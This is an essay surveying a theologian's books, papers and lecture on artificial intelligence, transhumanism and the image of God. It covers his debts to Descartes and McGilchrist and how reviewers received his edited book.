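A calling from God differs from a capacity such as intelligence, because nobody acquires a calling by becoming more intelligent. If intelligence made someone a person, a sufficiently intelligent machine would be a person too. Vocation therefore helps with the problem that robots pose for the usual accounts of the image of God, although it does not by itself rule out God calling a machine as well.

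The reviewer also noticed Williams's remark that people can be human without a body, as they are between death and resurrection. Many critics of the idea of machine persons say that human thought depends on a human body. But if human beings can exist for a time without one, as many Christians believe, a theologian cannot exclude machines just because they lack flesh and blood, and has to rely more on the argument from vocation.

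Mladin, who co-wrote the third chapter, was a researcher at Theos with a doctorate in systematic theology from Queen's University Belfast. Williams's college taught theology students from Queen's, so the two most likely knew each other from there. Mladin may also have had a connection to Wyatt, the other editor, because Theos had hosted Wyatt and Singler in 2017.

Surveillance capitalism is the business of collecting data about people's behaviour to predict, influence and profit from it. Mladin and Williams contrast the companies that do this with a God who knows everything about people and loves them. The companies treat people as mere data, which strips them of their dignity. Mladin and Williams recommend a different way of living, including "contentment rather than conspicuous consumption", according to NetGalley's reviewer.

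The comparison is good because it separates two objections that people often treat as one. God knows far more about a person than any company could, so Christians can hardly object to someone knowing everything about them, but they can object to what companies want the knowledge for. The second objection works well against an advertiser. It is less useful for judging a hospital or a public health agency that collects intimate data for a patient's own good, because the difficulty there is usually how much data to collect and who may see it, which good motives do not settle.

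### Reviews

Wyatt did much of the publicity. He presented the book at a Faraday seminar, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Robot Will See You Now*, and discussed it on his podcast, *Matters of Life and Death*. A week after publication, Premier Unbelievable announced that Mladin was the podcast's first guest. He and Wyatt talked about surveillance capitalism.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the editors had reached their lay readers. In *AI and all that*, a review for *Evangelicals Now*, Mary Mc Vicker (2023) said she found books on technology daunting but called this one "gripping far beyond my expectations". She thought its central theme was the Christian hope of a new heaven and a new earth. The reviewer on NetGalley found the book repetitive and would not eagerly recommend it to someone who was merely interested. The same reviewer thought the theological content was "pretty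 light" but found the surveillance chapter the most striking in the book.

Steven Croft (2021), the Bishop of Oxford, who had served on the House of Lords committee on AI, reviewed *The Robot Will See You Now* for the *Church Times* and advised people to read it backwards. He had once lost sleep over conscious machines, but by then he was more worried about narrow AI, which uses large amounts of data to perform limited tasks and was already affecting people's lives without regulation. He therefore found Parts 1 and 2 "a bit speculative and arm's-length" and thought the real substance was in Part 3. Williams's two solo chapters were in the parts Croft liked less, but Croft named the chapter Williams wrote with Mladin as one of the four at the heart of the book.

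Croft also wanted more about the gig economy, the medical benefits of AI, and bias and transparency when algorithms make decisions. The last omission is the most serious, because a biased algorithm can keep someone from getting a job or a loan today. It probably goes back to the Faraday project, where four of the five questions were about human nature and relationships and only one was about ethics and regulation. Croft was less fair to the earlier chapters. He wrote a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the question of what distinguishes a person from a good imitation seems less remote now that so many people talk to machines.

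Jennifer George (2022), head of computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, reviewed *The Robot Will See You Now* for *Ethics in Conversation*. She objected to Williams's sentence about the most familiar challenge "in the West" to the belief that human beings are essentially embodied. George, who grew up in Sri Lanka, found this mildly offensive because it seemed to leave out Christians elsewhere. She allowed that Williams may not have meant this, and he may only have been limiting his claim to the culture he knew.

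Her other criticism, which applies to the whole book, was that it should have said more about how Christian ethics differs from secular ethics. She asked whether anyone could compute a definition of sin if AI developers worked only with secular standards. Although the editors were writing for Christians, who may not need that difference explained, many AI developers are not Christians. A Christian who wants to influence them has to know which of his objections they could accept on their own terms.

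## Lectures and papers on artificial intelligence since 2022

After the book with Wyatt, Williams wrote an online essay on transhumanism (2022), a paper on Descartes (2024) and an article on theology and AI (2025). He also gave a public lecture in Belfast in 2024. He does not seem to have published anything on AI in 2026. In all this work he asks what separates human beings from anything they might build. He answers that God made human beings for a relationship with himself, which no engineer can reproduce.

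### Transhumanism and the image of God

Williams wrote the 2022 essay for an online symposium. Nathan Barczi, a pastor in Massachusetts with a doctorate from MIT, set the question in the Henry Center's *Can reflection on transhumanism help refine our understanding of the imago Dei?* (*imago Dei* is Latin for the image of God). Barczi thought transhumanism might expand the doctrine by opening new ways of being human, restrict it by closing some off, or draw attention to something theologians had overlooked.

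Williams (2022), in *Image and Transhumanism*, argued that a transhuman could not bear the image of God. In his view, a being bears it only if it has dominion (rule over the other creatures), shares in the condition of Adam, and receives God's summons to salvation in Christ. A transhuman might be capable of religious consciousness, but it would not be religious by constitution, as human beings are. Williams did not exclude all non-human beings, but he thought theologians would first have to establish how early hominins or extraterrestrials stood in relation to dominion and salvation.

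One of his reasons was that nobody conceives of the transhuman as essentially religious. But many secular people don't conceive of human beings that way either, and Williams thinks they are wrong. So what transhumanists believe about their creation cannot settle what it would be. A modified human being would presumably also have human ancestors, so it is hard to see why it would fall outside the condition of Adam. Williams may have avoided this problem by definition, since he had in mind a change radical enough to produce a new species. But Barczi had asked about gene editing, anti-ageing research and end-of-life care, most of which involves far smaller changes.

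Williams was more persuasive about equality. In the ancient Near East, "image of a god" was a title for kings, but in Genesis it applies to everyone. He called transhumanism "a luxurious indulgence" for a privileged few, though he granted that some transhumanists act out of anxiety about the world and hope that enhanced people will save the rest. But he also wrote that the lowliest human being has infinitely more worth than anything belonging to the transhuman. If transhumans ever existed and could suffer, this view would put them at the bottom of the kind of hierarchy he objected to.

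Barczi's own essay, *The Goodness of Creaturely Limitations* (2022), had appeared ten days earlier and emphasised the body. A pianist practising scales learns through physical repetition, and he thought that people who try to escape such limits misunderstand what they are. Unlike Williams's three conditions, this argument gives Christians a reason to hesitate over modest alterations too.

### The Belfast lecture

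Williams gave the Church of Ireland's annual theological lecture, "Artificial Intelligence: Religious Friend or Foe?", at Queen's University Belfast on 27 May 2024. The church has organised these lectures since 1957, according to The Hub Belfast's *Annual Theological Lecture*, and recent speakers include the theologian Alister McGrath and the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe. Danielle McCullagh, the chaplain who invited Williams, told the Diocese of Connor that he was among the leading Christian voices on AI in Britain and Ireland.

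Williams called his title provocative because AI means more than one thing, religious traditions differ, and "friend or foe" may be a false choice. The summary in the Diocese of Connor's *2024 Theological Lecture at Queen's now available online* (2024) lists his subjects as the brain, Western culture and the church, but does not include his answer. His paper on Descartes that year covered the same subjects, so it probably had much in common with the lecture.

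### Descartes and the thinking machine

Williams's paper "Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow of Descartes" appeared in *Faith and Thought*, the journal of the Victoria Institute, a British philosophical society that now works under the name Faith and Thought. The society held a symposium on AI in 2024 (Faith and Thought, *Implications of A.I*, 2024).

Williams argued that Descartes prepared the way for AI through what he said about the body and what he failed to prove about the mind. Descartes seems an unlikely ancestor of AI, because he held that the mind is immaterial and that matter, and therefore a machine, cannot think. Hobbes has a better claim to that role, as does Leibniz, who hoped to express thought in logical formulae.

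Descartes explained the whole human body, including the brain, as a machine. In his *Treatise on Man* he compared the nerves to the pipes that feed the fountains in royal gardens, and the cavities of the brain to storage tanks. He thought animals were only machines and the human mind was the one exception, so he needed a good argument for it.

In the *Meditations* Descartes argued that he could conceive of his mind without his body, and that a body is divisible but a mind is not. He published the second edition (1642) with seven sets of objections and his replies. None of the critics was satisfied with his account of mind and body. One replied that two things may be unable to exist separately even if we can conceive of them separately. The friar Marin Mersenne asked how Descartes had ruled out the possibility that thoughts were motions of the body. The philosopher Pierre Gassendi asked him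 to name something the mind does without the brain.

In 1747 the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie published *Man a Machine*. He praised Descartes for proving that animals were machines, but rejected the exception Descartes had made for the human mind.

La Mettrie is good evidence for Williams's case because he himself credited Descartes. But materialism does not lead directly to AI, since many materialists, as Williams admitted, think that thought requires flesh and blood. Williams also left out a passage in the *Discourse on Method* that counts against his case. Descartes predicted there that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it. This argument against thinking machines did not depend on his proof of an immaterial mind. Chatbots now routinely hold such conversations, so anyone who wants to deny that machines think needs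 a different argument.

Williams relied on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin to connect Descartes to the twentieth century. Toulmin thought that the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, had revived Descartes's ideal of strict rationality in a more extreme form. One member, Rudolf Carnap, published a book in 1928 that the leading AI textbook describes as perhaps the first theory of mind as a computational process. Williams admitted that he did not understand Carnap's logic well. The connection is plausible, but it is better evidence that the ideas are similar than that one influenced the other.

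### McGilchrist and the hemispheres of the brain

Williams took the rest of his diagnosis from Iain McGilchrist, a British psychiatrist who thinks the brain's two hemispheres attend to the world differently. In *Cerebral lateralization and religion*, McGilchrist (2019) described "a degree of specialization", in which the left tends to focus narrowly on detail while the right supports sustained attention. In his books he goes much further, arguing that the right hemisphere, which sees the whole, ought to be in charge, but that the analytic left has taken over in the West. As a result, he argues, people model living things on machines and trust only knowledge they can make explicit.

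Descartes is McGilchrist's main philosophical example. McGilchrist compares Descartes's detachment from his body to schizophrenia. He points to a passage in which Descartes looks out of his window at men crossing a square and remarks that he sees only hats and coats, which could conceal automata. According to Williams, Descartes saw human beings but thought he saw only automata, whereas "we see automata but think that we see human intelligence".

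This is a good line but unfair to Descartes, who goes on to say that he judges them to be men. His point was that recognising a person takes judgement as well as eyesight.

Only part of Williams's argument depends on McGilchrist. Williams said that theologians could not assess McGilchrist's neuroscience, and he cited him only to support what theology had to say anyway. Christians believe that human intelligence is basically religious, because God designed the brain for love of God and neighbour. On this view, an intelligence without that design cannot fundamentally resemble a human one, whatever tasks the two have in common. This claim does not require McGilchrist to be right, but Williams needed McGilchrist's theory to call AI a left-hemisphere project. He also made his most striking charge, that there is "a touch of madness in the story of AI", conditional on McGilchrist being right.

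Other scholars have questioned the theory. Several wrote commentaries on McGilchrist's 2019 paper, including the neuroscientist Michael Spezio. His *McGilchrist and hemisphere lateralization* (2019) examined the evidence. Another commentary was titled "McGilchrist's hemispheric homunculi". A homunculus is a little person inside the head, used in bad theories to explain what the whole person does. A theory about a master and a usurping emissary is open to the objection that it relies on such figures. Williams mentioned none of the commentaries.

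The theory also fits early AI better than current AI. Many early programs applied explicit logical rules, much as McGilchrist would expect of the left hemisphere. Current systems learn patterns from huge numbers of examples, and nobody can write down most of what they have learned as rules. Williams noted that AI had moved on since the 1950s but said he was not following that story. He would have needed to follow it to justify calling today's AI a left-hemisphere project.

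Daniel Siegel, a psychiatrist at UCLA, argues that relationships with other people shape the brain. Williams then combined this with his belief that God ultimately intends human beings for the community of the church, and concluded that the brain is wired for the church. He later conceded that this sounds risible or preposterous at first. Siegel's evidence supports only the claim about relationships, since brains also develop well in families that never go to church.

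Williams wondered whether Descartes might have thought differently if the church had been better. While doubting everything, Descartes lived by a provisional code that included keeping the religion of his childhood. Williams thought a church that taught love by example would have shown Descartes that people exist for relationships. He admitted that this was "an impossible conjecture".

### Dignity, uniqueness and the image of God

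Williams gave his fullest account of AI and the image of God in *Artificial Intelligence: What is at Theological Stake?*, which the *Scottish Bulletin of Evangelical Theology* published in 2025. His starting point was *The Age of AI*, a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google) and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They described how an AI system found an antibiotic by spotting molecular features that humans had missed and perhaps could not detect. They suggested that people who have defined themselves by reason may need to put dignity at the centre instead. Williams did not expect the limits of reason to trouble Christians, who already believe that God knows things they cannot, but he took up the question of dignity.

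Song had argued in the 2021 book that human dignity comes from God's calling and does not depend on uniqueness. Williams agreed with Song about the dangers of materialism but rejected this conclusion. In Genesis, being made in God's image sets humankind apart from the other creatures. Williams reasoned that if human dignity comes from the image, it must include something unique to humans.

This does not follow. If God had made another creature in his image, human beings would still bear the image and would be worth no less. Williams allowed for that possibility in 2022, when he declined to rule out extraterrestrials, but in 2025 he set them aside in a footnote. Song's position fits such a case better. The two men are still close, since both trace dignity to what God has done rather than to intelligence.

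Williams then discussed Herzfeld, who had compared three theological readings of the image of God with people's reasons for building AI. He added a fourth, which he thought she had wrongly omitted.

| Reading of the image | What the image consists in | What people want from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Reason or intelligence | A mirror of themselves |
| Function | Dominion over creation | A servant |
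| Relation | Relationships with God and others | A friend |
| Moral (added by Williams) | Righteousness before God | No counterpart |

Many Protestants have held the moral reading, and it goes back to the early church. Williams pointed out that nobody set out to create AI for moral excellence in God's sight, though developers may want it to behave ethically.

He seems to have overlooked this reading himself in 2017. He told the Henry Center that people could now attribute three of the readings to robots, and those three were Herzfeld's. Robots did not satisfy the fourth, but he did not base his argument on it. He wrote that, whichever reading is correct, human dignity centres on a capacity for relationship with God, which includes moral agency. This is close to Herzfeld's third reading. His main change since 2017 has been to separate relationship with God from relationship with people. A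 robot's ability to pass for a friend is not evidence that God has a relationship with it.

### Could God enter into a relationship with a machine?

Williams held that humans could not build a machine with humankind's relationship to God. He argued that God made humankind as a whole for this relationship, and that nobody has any idea how to engineer that. God also relates to individuals in different ways, which an engineer cannot control. And each person's relationship belongs to a shared religious history that humans cannot make a machine part of.

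These reasons all concern what engineers cannot do. Parents can't engineer or control their child's relationship with God either, but Williams does not doubt that children are made for one. His argument shows that the relationship is God's to give, but leaves open whom God might give it to.

Williams saw the problem and asked whether God could freely enter into such a relationship with something humans had made. He said that any discussion had to deal with AI consciousness first, but after turning to that, he never answered the question. He did rule out, on theological grounds, a machine consciousness significantly like that of people made in God's image, but he gave no further argument for this. In 2024 he had avoided a similar question, which came from Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines. Turing considered the objection that only souls think, and replied that an omnipotent God could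 give a soul to an elephant or a machine. Williams recounted this and proposed to ignore "this particular elephant".

Williams's three conditions from 2022 would have helped. Christians have no reason to think that God has given machines a share in Adam's condition or called them to salvation in Christ. That would justify saying that AI does not bear the image of God, but Williams made the stronger claim that it cannot.

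Williams concluded "rather tentatively" that theology has no specific stake in whether AI could be conscious. He followed the Christian neuroscientist Donald MacKay in leaving the matter mainly to science and philosophy. He noted that Christianity does not commit anyone to believing that the earth orbits the sun, but that Christians do not therefore treat it as an open question. He was also wary of saying that minds need flesh and blood. Herzfeld emphasises how much of the nervous system lies outside the brain, which makes it hard to see how anyone could upload a mind to a computer. Williams thought this a fair point, but noted that Paul expected the resurrection body not to consist of flesh and blood. He added that this gives no support to AI, because the resurrection body succeeds an earthly one.

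Williams was firmer about rights. He held that human rights belong to beings made in God's image, so Christians have their own reason to deny robots social and political rights like those of humans. That argument does not settle how people should treat a conscious robot. Animals do not bear God's image either, yet most Christians think it wrong to torture them. If a machine could suffer, Christians would owe it some consideration too, so AI consciousness seems to matter more for them than Williams allowed. He did accept that they would have to address it theologically if it became likely.

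### Babel, war and regulation

In all three papers Williams compared modern technology to the tower of Babel, whose builders in Genesis wanted to make a name for themselves and feared being scattered. He read the first eleven chapters of Genesis as a story of dominion gone wrong, from Eve's delusion that the forbidden fruit would make her wise to the delusion of a whole society at Babel. In 2022 he thought transhumanism looked like the same clash with God. In 2024 he wrote of a "madness of the human spirit" wherever people pursue AI in a transhumanist spirit and without reference to a Creator. He limited this criticism to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and called the gains from AI undeniable. By 2025 he only asked whether AI belonged with Babel, and he denied that this committed him to an apocalyptic view.

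The question is easier to defend than the diagnosis. Williams quoted the Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad, who called pride and anxiety the basic forces of culture. If von Rad was right, they also led people to build cathedrals and hospitals, so finding them among AI developers does not show that anything is especially wrong with AI.

Williams did not claim to be balanced. He admitted to oversimplifying transhumanism in 2022, and he described the 2025 article as exploring "an angle". He did not dwell on AI's merits in that article, and his only constructive response was an appeal to the life of the church, which he cheerfully called "beige".

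This angle excludes much of the public debate about AI. Williams opened the 2025 article with lethal autonomous weapons and called the ethical issues vital and urgent, but gave no view on whether governments should ban such weapons. He then discussed British and German defence planners, who had considered using AI to enhance human abilities. He summarised their reasoning with some sarcasm: enhancement is dangerous and unethical, but other nations will do it, so we need an ethical framework that lets us consider it. He was most interested in the planners' mention of transhumanism.

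He did not discuss whether humans could lose control of advanced AI or go extinct because of it, and he proposed no regulation. His most concrete example of a present harm is in a footnote about job interviews that use AI. The software can mark down disabled applicants for poor eye contact or a lack of vocal enthusiasm, although the law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation.

Williams acknowledged that global events might show his article to be "theology idling", but he still thought that the question of what it is to be human offered the best perspective on AI's many uses. This is doubtful for weapons and hiring software, since people who disagree completely about the image of God can agree on which uses to forbid.

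Neither Song nor Herzfeld seems to have published a reply to the 2025 article, and Barczi does not seem to have answered the 2022 essay.
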